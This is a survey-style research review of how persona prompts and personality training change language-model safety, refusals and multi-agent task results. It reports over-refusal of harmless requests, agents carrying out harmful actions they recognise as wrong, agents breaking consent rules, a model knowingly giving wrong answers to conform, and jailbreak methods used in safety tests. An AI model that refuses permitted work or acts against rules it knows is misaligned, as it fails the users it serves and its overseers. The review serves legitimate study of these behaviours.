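If traits can weaken safety, strengthening the right ones might improve it. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on just 66 statements from personality questionnaires. Each statement, such as "I insult people", described low agreeableness, low conscientiousness or emotional instability, and the desired answer was always "I do not agree with this statement". None described a dangerous request.

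For each statement, the method, latent adversarial training, finds a small change to the model's activations that pushes it towards agreeing, then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite that change. After 30 rounds, Qwen3-8B almost never complied with harmful requests from a standard test, whether they were made directly or through one of five automated methods for getting past refusals. Llama 3 8B also became much safer. For Mistral 7B, the success rate fell by an average of 82% across the six kinds of request, but direct requests still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%.

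Scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness changed little, partly because Merzouk and colleagues stopped training Qwen3-8B when its ability began to decline. Mistral 7B kept its MMLU score, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 59%. The clearest drawback was that Qwen3-8B refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous (66%, up from 53%). After the same kind of training on 4,947 harmful requests, the refusal rate for these harmless requests was 99%.

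Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a model's representations of personality and of harm avoidance share some structure, so strengthening one strengthens the other. Their control experiments complicate this explanation. Training on statements about artistic interests, intellect and sociability also brought the success rate of direct harmful requests down to 5%. Training on random answers did the same, as did training on reversed answers, which taught the model to agree with statements such as "I insult people". But these versions damaged the model's ability much more. The content of the traits therefore helped preserve ability, but it wasn't necessary for reducing harmful answers. A model will also give fewer harmful answers if it has become less capable or more inclined to reject whatever it reads.

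### Shared structure or a different request

Other evidence also links character to rule-following. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* found that training on questionnaire answers made models more willing to endorse harm. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an effect in the other direction, from unsafe behaviour to trait scores. Adding an invented word to the system prompt of a model trained to behave unsafely lowered its conscientiousness and agreeableness on the TRAIT questionnaire and raised its Dark Triad scores almost to the maximum. The word had no ordinary meaning for the model to rely on. But these are questionnaire scores, and the model may have learned to play a stereotypical villain.

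Alternatively, a persona may change how the model interprets a request. "Is this action wrong?" becomes "What would an immoral person say about this action?", and the model may answer the second question correctly. This explanation fits the experiment by Fitz and colleagues well, because their prompt explicitly asked for responses that matched the character. It also fits Cao's finding that most characters moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones before the model began to reply.

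Context can have such effects without any induced trait. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless agent tasks by default, 38.1% when given a short biography of the user, and 46.0% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. The added context may have made the same tasks seem riskier for that user.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found evidence that a persona can affect whether a model expresses a refusal it has already computed, so misunderstanding the request can't be the whole explanation.

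The two accounts lead to different predictions about unfamiliar rules. Suppose a company tells an agent never to rename a file on a Tuesday. If conscientiousness and rule-following share internal structure, training a model to be more conscientious should make it follow this rule more reliably, even if the training never mentioned files or dates. If a persona mainly changes what the model is being asked to do, its effect should depend on whether the character implies an obvious way to behave. A careless character might forget the rule, but being extraverted implies little about whether to follow it. In that case, telling the model that its character applies only to its tone should remove most of the effect.

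A prompt that says "conscientious" can't settle the question because of lexical leakage, so a fair test needs training or steering based on examples that don't involve obeying rules. The safety tests above don't meet this requirement, since they mostly concern kinds of harm that appear many times in models' training. The evidence so far favours the changed-request account for persona prompts but is inconclusive for training.

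### Knowing a rule and following it

A model that answers a question about a rule correctly may still break the rule during a task. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents carried out 18 to 51% of the harmful actions that the tasks made possible. When asked separately about the actions they had carried out, they said to stop in 81 to 89% of cases. Agents that reasoned before acting often put the relevant facts together and confirmed the action anyway.

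The same problem occurs in longer tasks. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acting on behalf of patients read the instructions on consent in 76% of runs but still often broke them. Runs with violations were longer than valid ones (80 steps versus 56), so the agents weren't taking shortcuts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes failing to recognise a constraint from recognising it but not obeying it, and suggests that the two may need different training.

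The gap also varies by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that models identified a harm and then gave guidance on it anyway 4% of the time for trafficking and 79% of the time for surveillance. That difference is hard to explain by a single general tendency to follow rules.

Judgement and action may depend on partly separate processes. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that three kinds of model sometimes judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it. Changing the internal signals behind the judgement had only a weak effect on the preference. A conscientious persona could therefore raise a model's ETHICS score without changing its actions, or make its actions more careful without raising the score. To distinguish these effects, an experiment would have to vary the trait, ask the agent about a rule in a separate session, and record whether it follows that rule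 during the task.

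## Coding, research and other agent work

A persona can change an agent's tone at every step of building software or drafting a research proposal without changing the final product. Keluskar and colleagues tested when a change in tone affects the result by inducing high or low agreeableness in whole teams of agents working on coding, research and bargaining tasks.

### One trait in three kinds of work

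The tasks came from *MultiAgentBench*, a benchmark by Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025). In coding, three agents build a game by exchanging messages and editing a shared file, for up to five rounds. In research, five agents discuss a topic and write up a new research idea. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller exchange offers for a consumer product until they agree or give up. For coding and research, a language model judges how many milestones, or intermediate goals, the team has reached.

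Keluskar and colleagues used four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the agents in a team had the same persona, made from the adjective lists described earlier, or none. To measure how the agents talked, GPT-4o-mini labelled each part of a message as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgement of someone else's contribution. The measure φ (phi) is the share of these acts that open up or challenge ideas instead of accepting them:

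φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) / (questions + disagreements + suggestions + acknowledgements)

Without a persona, 15% of GPT-4o's acts in coding were questions, 29% were suggestions and 56% were acknowledgements. Questions and suggestions together gave a φ of .44. Low agreeableness raised φ to .93. Grok-3 showed the same increase, while Claude rose from .77 to .93 and DeepSeek from .68 to .95. High agreeableness changed φ by at most .12. Neither conscientiousness nor openness, which the researchers tested only in coding, produced the same pattern.

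A team could have a high φ without being rude. DeepSeek reached a φ of .95 mostly by making suggestions, and GPT-4o disagreed constantly without any hostile language. Claude, by contrast, was hostile in 43% of its message segments, and one of its agents opened with "Listen up, you incompetent fool."

The table gives the average number of milestones under three conditions: no persona, the low-agreeableness adjectives, and a more neutral description of a disagreeable character.

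| Model | Coding: none / low / neutral | Research: none / low / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.7 / 5.8 / 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 |

In coding, only Grok-3's drop under low agreeableness was statistically significant. In research, GPT-4o reached two-thirds fewer milestones, DeepSeek 40% fewer and Grok-3 30% fewer. Claude's milestone count did not fall in either task, even though it was insulting.

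### Loaded wording

The damage might come from the disapproval in words such as "cold" and "harsh" rather than from the trait itself. The neutral description instead called the agent candid and "skeptical of consensus". If disapproving words were the only cause, every model should have stayed near its baseline under this description.

With the neutral description, GPT-4o recovered about three-quarters of its lost research milestones, but Grok-3 and DeepSeek recovered only about a tenth or less. The models also diverged in how they talked. With the loaded adjectives, φ was between .93 and .95 in all four, while with the neutral description it ranged from .44 in Grok-3 to .89 in DeepSeek, and disagreements almost disappeared. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that loaded wording amplifies the effect of low agreeableness and that the rest of the effect depends on the model.

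The adjective prompt uses "very" seven times and the neutral prompt does not use it, so part of the recovery could come from inducing the trait less strongly rather than from removing the disapproval. The control also does not rule out that the models were obeying the prompt, because "skeptical of consensus" is close to a behavioural anchor in a task that requires a team to agree on an idea.

### Refusing a deal or bargaining hard

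Agreeableness had its largest effect in bargaining. The table shows how many of the 100 negotiations in each condition ended in a deal. Grok-3 never reached a deal, with or without a persona.

| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

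If a model treated "very uncooperative" as an order to refuse, its agreement rate would be near zero. Keluskar and colleagues therefore added a control in which they told agents to keep making proposals but never finalise a deal, then compared how often agents moved away from their opening offer.

GPT-4o moved in 95% of negotiations without a persona, 90% with low agreeableness and 63% under the never-accept instruction. DeepSeek moved in 88% without a persona and 87% under the instruction, but only 47% with low agreeableness. Claude moved in 36% with low agreeableness. Under the instruction it never moved and ended the negotiation on its first turn.

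The disagreeable agents therefore did more than flatly refuse. GPT-4o's agents still haggled before turning down the final price, and DeepSeek's held to their opening offers more stubbornly than agents forbidden to accept. But the control tests only one instruction, and a model that followed "very uncooperative" and "very selfish" in its own way at each turn could also haggle without ever accepting. Both sides also had the same persona, so the 1% doesn't show how a disagreeable agent would do against an ordinary partner.

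The results for high agreeableness also fit poorly with the researchers' suggestion that training has already made these models about as cooperative as a prompt can make them. When the task required a concession, both GPT-4o and Claude nearly doubled their agreement rates.

### Does code protect a quarrelling team?

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between coding and research to what each produces. Code must follow syntax rules and meet its specification, regardless of how the agents writing it talked to each other. These constraints narrow the range of possible results and so filter out the effects of a bad discussion. A research idea has no such constraints, so a bad discussion leads directly to a bad idea.

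The way the teams were graded weakens this explanation. A language model judged the coding milestones, rather than a compiler or a set of tests. *UniACE* (2026), which adapts the same coding tasks for another benchmark, also has a language model grade the finished file. GPT-4o's average scores for whether the teams' code could run were between 1.2 and 2.4 out of 5. If much of the code couldn't run, it hadn't met the formal constraints that were supposed to protect it. The scores for overall code quality ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, which left almost no room for low agreeableness to lower them.

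The coding experiment may also have been too small to detect real harm. Its published averages are consistent with roughly 9 to 15 runs per condition, compared with 30 in research. GPT-4o's drop in coding had a Cohen's *d* of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 1.46, which includes the *d* of 1.41 that counted as severe damage in research. DeepSeek's interval for coding, −0.49 to 1.36, also includes its research figure of 0.78. Claude's coding milestones rose 45% with high agreeableness, from 12.1 to 17.5, and the researchers don't count even that as significant, so the lack of a significant change in coding is weak evidence that performance stayed the same.

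Another possibility is that messages contribute so little to coding that rude ones do little harm. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to add different features to the same program, then tested the combined code. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly change the success rate.

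Newer models have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on requests that called for incompatible edits to the same code. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded in 62% of cases. Two agents working at the same time succeeded in 16% without messages and 20% with them. When the second agent could start from the first one's finished code, they succeeded in 54%, so access to the code helped far more than messages did. Messages helped more when the two features only had to fit together, raising the average success rate for open models from 53% to 66%.

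The teams in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment shared a file, and *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that agents in this benchmark can inspect, edit and review files as well as send messages. An insulted agent could therefore keep working from the file, which would protect the result even if the code never ran. The result would also be protected if the persona faded during a long coding session, but the φ of .93 suggests that it persisted at least in the messages.

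A pilot with mixed teams fits none of these explanations well. Keluskar and colleagues placed a single disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team. When it was the second of three agents, Grok-3's coding milestones fell to 7.1 and DeepSeek's to 5.3, below the 10.9 and 8.8 scored by teams made up entirely of disagreeable agents. The second agent revised the first one's code, so perhaps a harsh reviser discards useful work. As the lead agent, it did much less damage in Grok-3 teams, and GPT-4o's research milestones stayed close to normal at 9.7. A larger experiment would need to confirm that a single disagreeable agent can harm a team's code.

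Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), in *Agents with Feelings?*, gave 282 programming problems to teams of a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, and graded the code by running it. They tested 54 combinations of personality and emotion on four open models. For each model, the share of problems solved was 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points higher with the best combination than with the worst. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of 54 conditions, and the best combinations for one model were seldom the best for another (an average rank correlation of .05).

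Conscientiousness had a more consistent effect on how the teams worked. Highly conscientious reviewers asked for revisions on 75% of problems, compared with 58% for those low in the trait, and were almost twice as likely to demand changes to code that was already correct. Their teams used 31% more tokens, but had slightly lower odds of solving a problem, roughly equivalent to a drop from 40% to 38%. Ding and colleagues didn't study agreeableness, but their results show that tests can prevent most, though not all, of the effect that a large change in working habits would otherwise have on the outcome.

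### Identities that have nothing to do with the task

A persona can change an agent's results even when it implies no particular way of doing the task. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested 23 personas on three models, telling them they were, for example, Asian, Hindu, female or a farmer. The agents did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, operated a computer through typed commands and queried a database.

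The card game showed the largest changes. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 19.1 points, from 78.2 without a persona to 59.1 as someone from America. DeepSeek V3's fell by 26.2 points, from 71.2 to 45.0, as someone from Africa, and Qwen3 235B's fell by 23.8 as a white person. Scores on the computer and database tasks usually moved by 5 points or less. Some personas raised scores, as when DeepSeek's household score rose from 86 to 92 with a Black or Asian persona.

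Cao and colleagues interpret the changes as social stereotypes that affect actions. Some of the results resemble stereotypes, such as GPT-4o-mini's lower household-task scores with a male persona. But the persona came in a short opening exchange that the baseline didn't have, and all six racial and geographic personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen3's card scores. Any such exchange might have caused some of the drop. Testing a persona with no demographic content, such as "you are a person", would have separated the effect of the exchange from the effect of stereotypes. The household scores are all even numbers, which would fit 50 tasks, so a change of 4 points could be a difference of two tasks.

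These personas, though not personality traits, show why experiments on traits need an irrelevant persona as a control. In coding, Keluskar and colleagues' tests of conscientiousness and openness partly serve as this control. The researchers ran no equivalent tests on research tasks, where the damage was greatest, so some of that damage might come from giving the agents any unusual character.

### The agent that makes the decision

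Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, changed the persona of the agent that made the final decision. Seven agents played the staff of a spinal surgery department and discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The department's chair then decided whether to operate now, order more tests, treat without surgery or postpone the decision. The reports on each patient were identical in every run, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed.

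The researchers wrote each persona in two versions. The first gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly. The second described only temperament and motives, and avoided a list of words including "surgery", "test", "delay" and "family". The table shows how often the chair chose to operate immediately.

| Chair | Persona as rules | Persona as traits only |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 57% |
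| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

With trait descriptions, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant one kept 76%. This is good evidence that a persona can change a decision without naming any of the options, although a phrase such as "inclined to stop weighing further evidence" still partly describes how to decide. When Bai and colleagues ran ten of the cases with a different model as chair and deputy, using the personas written as rules, the rates were 50% without a persona, 80% with the autocratic chair and 0% with the avoidant one.

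The personas mainly changed when the department would operate. Surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of decisions under every persona. The traits-only versions reproduced the autocratic chair's haste and the avoidant chair's extra tests. The rules version also made the chair drop its backup plan or pass the decision to the family, but the traits-only versions did not. Training may have made the models unlikely to break medical norms unless prompted to.

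A strong persona can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. All three runs of a case agreed 50% of the time without a persona, 85% with the autocratic chair and 90% with the avoidant one. But a chair that operates in 93% of cases will usually make the same choice in all three runs, and chance alone would have produced agreement of 81% and 86%.

Prompts that assign a medical specialty seem to have much less influence on decisions. Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, gave GPT-5 specialist roles in 100 simulated discussions of gastrointestinal cancer. The roles changed its language but not the structure of its decisions. The surgery experiment used different models and diseases, but the difference in prompts may also matter, since an anxious temperament suggests how much certainty to demand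 before acting, while a specialist's title suggests vocabulary and knowledge.

### Choosing a colleague

Agents increasingly choose which other agents to work with, so a persona can affect a team before any work begins. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a partner from six short profiles for tasks such as planning, analysis and generating ideas. Five profiles were high in one Big Five trait each, and the sixth was balanced. According to the prompt, all six had the same model, tools, speed and cost.

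An agent with no persona picked the conscientious candidate in 68.7% of 150 trials, the open one in 22% and the neurotic one in 9.3%. It chose the open candidate for every creative task, and often chose the neurotic one to find flaws in an analysis. It never chose the agreeable candidate, and neither did choosing agents with a personality in 225 further trials. In human teams, by contrast, agreeableness is one of the traits most closely associated with good performance.

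The profiles' wording probably explains much of this. The conscientious candidate was described as one that "reliably finishes what it starts", which is useful in almost any job, while the agreeable one was described as "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". Each profile included a strength and a weakness, but these traits weren't equally relevant to the tasks. None of the tasks was a negotiation, where an agreeable partner might have been more attractive.

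Agents with a personality chose a partner with the same personality in 11.1% of trials, less often than the 16.7% expected from random choice. A better comparison is 20%, the rate if every agent had chosen as the one without a persona did. Conscientious agents account for most of the shortfall. They chose a conscientious partner only 28.9% of the time and otherwise mostly chose a vigilant or imaginative one, often explaining that they already covered the planning themselves. Wang and colleagues didn't have the chosen pairs do the work, so it is unclear whether these choices would have improved the results.

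### When manner reaches the outcome

These results seem to depend more on whether the persona bears on the action that decides the outcome than on whether the task involves code or text. Claude's hostile teams produced research as good as its ordinary teams did, and Grok-3 lost similar shares of its milestones in coding (24%) and research (30%). A negotiation ends when somebody accepts, which a disagreeable character is least inclined to do. A surgical chair has to decide how much evidence is enough, and haste or anxiety directly changes that threshold. Most edits to a program have no friendly or unfriendly version, so an abusive agent can still write the function that the task requires.

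How an agent communicates can also affect the outcome through other agents, if they depend on what it says. Members of a research team have to build on each other's proposals. With low agreeableness, Grok-3's φ in research rose from .58 to .93, leaving few acknowledgements to show that anyone had taken up an idea. Programmers who share a file depend less on conversation, but a persona that affects how an agent revises others' work could still do harm through the file, as the results from mixed teams suggest.

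Preventing agents from messaging each other would help separate these routes. If a disagreeable team writes better research when its members can read one another's drafts but can't send messages, the harm came through conversation. If the work is just as poor, the persona has affected what each agent does on its own. The same comparison in coding, scored by running the program, would show whether formal constraints protect the result or the agents had been able to ignore each other.

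## Trait or instruction: testing whether the prompt's words do the work

A persona can change an agent's decisions without giving it anything like a trait. If a model cooperates after being described as cooperative, there are at least four possible reasons.

- The prompt names the action (lexical leakage), most directly through a behavioural anchor such as "prefers conversation" in a game with a "talk" action.
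- The model responds to the approval or disapproval in loaded wording.
- The model guesses what the experimenter expects and supplies it. Psychologists call this a demand effect.
- The model has a general tendency that also affects choices the prompt never mentioned.

Suppose that "You are kind and highly cooperative" makes a model cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter could remove the action word and write "You are kind and feel for other people." A less flattering version might read "You are sentimental, gullible and far too soft on people." A third version could keep the kind character and add "The researchers expect kindness to make no difference in this game." The table shows what should happen to the extra cooperation if only one explanation is true.

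| Explanation | No action word | Unflattering words | Stated expectation of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the action | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Loaded wording | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Demand effect | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| General trait | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Real results would be less clear, because several causes can operate at once and "kind" is fairly close in meaning to "cooperative". The size of each drop in the effect would therefore matter more than whether the effect survived.

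### One set of choices, three stories

A general trait should also hold when the setting changes. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested this with three text games that offer the same choices but tell different stories. The agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on an island, an engineer tracing a computer fault, or a detective solving a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The agent can use each source only once per stage, and it carries only its last answer into the next stage.

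The ten personas were learning styles, such as "methodical and thorough", rather than Big Five traits, and their descriptions stayed the same in every game. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b each played seven scenarios of every game three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions. The table shows GPT-4o's average share of each action.

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
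| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models had the same preferences. The story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variance in reading, talking and testing than the persona did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training text, where medicine goes with consultation, computing with documentation and crime with forensic tests. They predicted that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the other three, and it did (21% against 18%). Reading more was associated with success in the computer game, but GPT-4o did worse on the island when it talked more.

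A large effect of the story does not rule out traits. People talk more at a party than in a library, but an extravert talks more than others in both. If the personas have traits, they should still differ from one another in the same ways when the story changes.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the persona from 16 measures of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent reading. Within a single story, it was right about 32% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they trained it on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy was 10.4%.

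That figure probably understates how much carried over. In four of the six combinations of training and test story, the classifier labelled 71 to 97% of sessions as the conversational persona. The new story had apparently shifted behaviour so far that the classifier couldn't separate the personas, even if they still differed. Keeping only the five most consistent personas raised accuracy to 21.0%, but always guessing the same one of the five would score 20%.

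The Behavioral Consistency Index deals with this problem by removing the story's overall effect first. For each of the 16 measures, it expresses how far a persona is from the average of all personas in that story:

*z* = (persona's average − story's average) / story's standard deviation

It then correlates the persona's 16 *z*-scores in one story with those in another, and averages the results for the three pairs of stories:

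index = (*r*(island, computer) + *r*(island, mansion) + *r*(computer, mansion)) / 3

An index of 1 means the persona departs from the average in the same pattern everywhere, and an index near 0 means little of that pattern carries over. GPT-4o's conversational persona had correlations of −.23, .13 and .76, which give an index of .22.

When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the indices exceeded .33. At least five of Llama's personas were above that level, with the conversational one at .80, while none of GPT-4o's were. The failure to carry over therefore depends partly on the model, since Llama kept several personas recognisable across all three stories.

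### Removing the anchor words

Wang and colleagues argue that behavioural anchors explain which personas carry over. They define an anchor as any measure on which a persona differs from the average by at least 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction in all three stories. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in the index. This result is nearly circular, because a persona that differs from the average in the same direction in every story will tend to have a high index whatever its description says.

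Counting action words in the descriptions avoids the circularity, but the count did not significantly predict how well the classifier recognised a persona in a new story. The description of the quick, intuitive persona contained none of the listed action words, and that persona had the second-highest index.

Wang and colleagues tested the wording directly in an experiment on GPT-4o. They changed the opening of the conversational persona from "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making" and ran 63 sessions with each version. The index fell 95%, from .22 to .01.

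The percentage overstates the result. The index started below the .33 threshold that separates a persona from random labels, and most of the drop came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the diamond theft. The new wording is also academic jargon, so GPT-4o may have responded to its obscurity as well as to the missing action words. "Likes to work things out with other people" would have been a fairer test. Even with the jargon, the persona talked more than average in all three stories and kept 21 to 39% of the original's extra talking.

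Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a persona that wants to examine every source, and the persona's index fell from .86 to .37. However, the same persona has an index of about zero on the same model in their main results, so the size of this drop is hard to interpret.

Direct orders did not have the same effect in every story either. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing, the requested action became more frequent in eight of nine cases, but its share still varied between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points. Because the story affects both traits and instructions, uneven transfer can't distinguish one from the other. In another test, they replaced the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_BETA", and the stories' influence did not weaken. With only 21 sessions, they could not compare personas under the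 codes to see whether "prefers conversation" still affects the model's choices when no action has a matching name.

Other experiments show that wording also matters outside these games. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes, including age and tolerance for risk, changed six small open models' choices between two answers. After they reworded the prompts, the pattern of effects fitted to the old wording predicted every model's new choices less well than a pattern fitted to the new wording. Changing only the examples in the prompt often reduced accuracy less. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found that close paraphrases of a single role instruction substantially changed how well a model reproduced known effects from human research.

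### When the model knows the experiment

Demand effects may be a smaller problem in people than psychologists once feared. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the results. Models may be more susceptible, since their training data describes many of the experiments that researchers give them. According to *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), models also describe themselves more flatteringly on a personality questionnaire when they can identify it as one.

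In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) designed experiments to separate a model's tendencies from its knowledge of psychology. Bose used a textbook version of each classic experiment and a version with invented content, and the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Bose also varied the persona, describing the agreeable one as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly" and the disagreeable one as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

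One experiment used Asch's conformity test, in which five scripted agents give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. The table shows how often each model gave that answer too.

| Model | No persona, not named | No persona, named | Agreeable, named | Agreeable, named, invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 46.2% | 3.8% |
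| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 83.3% | 96.7% | 85.8% |

Naming the experiment was enough to make gpt-oss-120b conform. It gave the right answer and then said it would follow the group anyway. This looks like a demand effect, although the word "conformity" in the prompt may also have worked as an instruction.

Llama 3.3 70B's conformity fell from 46.2% to 3.8% when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines. The model was probably relying on its memory of the famous experiment rather than showing an agreeable character, since a general wish to fit in should have survived the change. The comparison is not exact, because the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even when they answered alone.

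Bose concedes that the wording of the personas overlaps with the outcomes measured. "Values group harmony" comes close to telling a model to agree with the group, and "comfortable disagreeing with others" comes close to telling it not to. Bose therefore describes the results as effects of these two sentences rather than of agreeableness. Han and colleagues used personas that did not mention groups, such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and these had almost no effect on how often models gave in to a user.

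Bose had specified a control that would describe the personas through behaviour, but had not run it. It would help only if the behaviours described differed from the one being measured. For example, "lets other drivers merge" could test for a general trait, but "goes along with the group" would increase the overlap between the prompt and the measured behaviour. Bose also proposed mislabelling the task, for example by calling a conformity task a study of anchoring, to find out whether the model's behaviour follows the label or the task.

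In another experiment, one agent asked another for a favour that required a sacrifice, sometimes after doing one itself. The agent with the agreeable persona agreed 100% of the time and the one with the disagreeable persona almost never did, whether or not the other agent had helped first. A person with either trait would normally take circumstances into account to some extent, so this looks more like obedience to the prompt.

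Overlap between the wording of the persona and the task can't explain everything Bose found. As prospect theory predicts, people choose a sure option more often when a problem describes outcomes as gains than when it describes them as losses. With the experiment named and no persona, gpt-oss-120b chose the sure option 62 percentage points more often for gains. With the disagreeable persona, it chose the sure option 32 points less often for gains than for losses, although the persona's description does not mention gambling. The model may have known the expected result and played a contrarian, but the persona also cut the choice of the sure option from nearly 100% to about 50% when the prompt did not name the experiment.

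Having any persona can also matter. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120b to divide points between two groups in a named study, it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. The traits can't easily explain this drop, since opposite traits led to similar refusal rates. Testing a persona that consists only of a name would show whether the traits contributed anything.

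Hiding an experiment's purpose can also distort its results. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy a product at various prices. When they raised the price, the model also treated competing products as more expensive, so the experiment changed two things at once. An agreeable persona might similarly lead a model to treat its opponent as friendlier. Gui and Toubia recommend revealing the experiment's design to the model, which improved their simulations of human shoppers. This is risky for persona experiments, as the jump from 0% to 83.3% in the conformity test suggests. Describing the opponent while keeping the hypothesis hidden may be safer, though models can give too much weight to any detail in the prompt.

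### Whether following instructions and having a trait are rivals

On a broad view, any reliable disposition is a trait. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) comes close to this view when it treats a model's average answer across many phrasings as its underlying tendency. By that standard, a model that cooperates whenever its prompt calls it cooperative has a cooperative disposition as long as the prompt is there. The disposition is real even though the prompt's words cause it, and a company that wants a polite assistant has no reason to care whether the politeness comes from the prompt.

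A stricter view requires the trait to affect actions that the prompt never mentioned. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, draw on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that one trait can produce different responses in different situations. An agreeable person might reassure a friend in one conversation and accept a compromise in another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly requires models that simulate people to keep resembling humans when the prompt and the task change.

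The stricter view is more useful for prediction. Calling an agent "agreeable" implies how it will behave in untested situations, which we can't infer from its obeying the word "cooperative". The autocratic and avoidant surgical chairs described earlier come closer to meeting the stricter requirement, since their personas affected their choices without naming the options.

Transfer to new situations doesn't prove that the model is doing more than following instructions. A capable model can read "you are kind", work out what a kind person would do in an unfamiliar situation, and do it. Instruction-following and having a trait are therefore competing explanations only when the instruction is narrow. A model obeying a broad instruction to be a certain kind of person would behave much like one that had the trait, until someone removed the prompt.

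### Controls

Zhang and colleagues derived their steering direction from examples of behaviour to keep trait words out of it. For each Big Five trait, they used 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of people high in the trait and one typical of people low in it. They then looked for features in a small DeepSeek model that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After a paraphrase changed most of the vocabulary, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature did not depend on particular words.

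Raising the extraversion feature increased the share of extraverted choices on the TRAIT questionnaire from 45% to 66%, and lowering it reduced the share to 40%. The openness feature had little effect. On a separate test of social skills, the agreeableness feature improved anger management but worsened performance on several tasks that called for self-direction. These results fit Allport's idea of a trait better than a model cooperating because it was prompted to, although both tests use set scenarios with nothing at stake.

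A refusal control can also reveal effects that don't appear in the final outcome. In the bargaining experiment by Keluskar and colleagues, Grok-3 never reached a deal, but it moved from its opening offer in 94% of negotiations without a persona, 70% when told never to accept, and 56% with low agreeableness.

Disguising a familiar game is simpler. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses presenting the two moves as a choice between yellow and blue, so the model is less likely to recognise the game.

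| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: describe the same trait in other, preferably neutral, words | An effect that depends on one set of words or on their disapproval | The new words may be weaker, or may name the action in another way |
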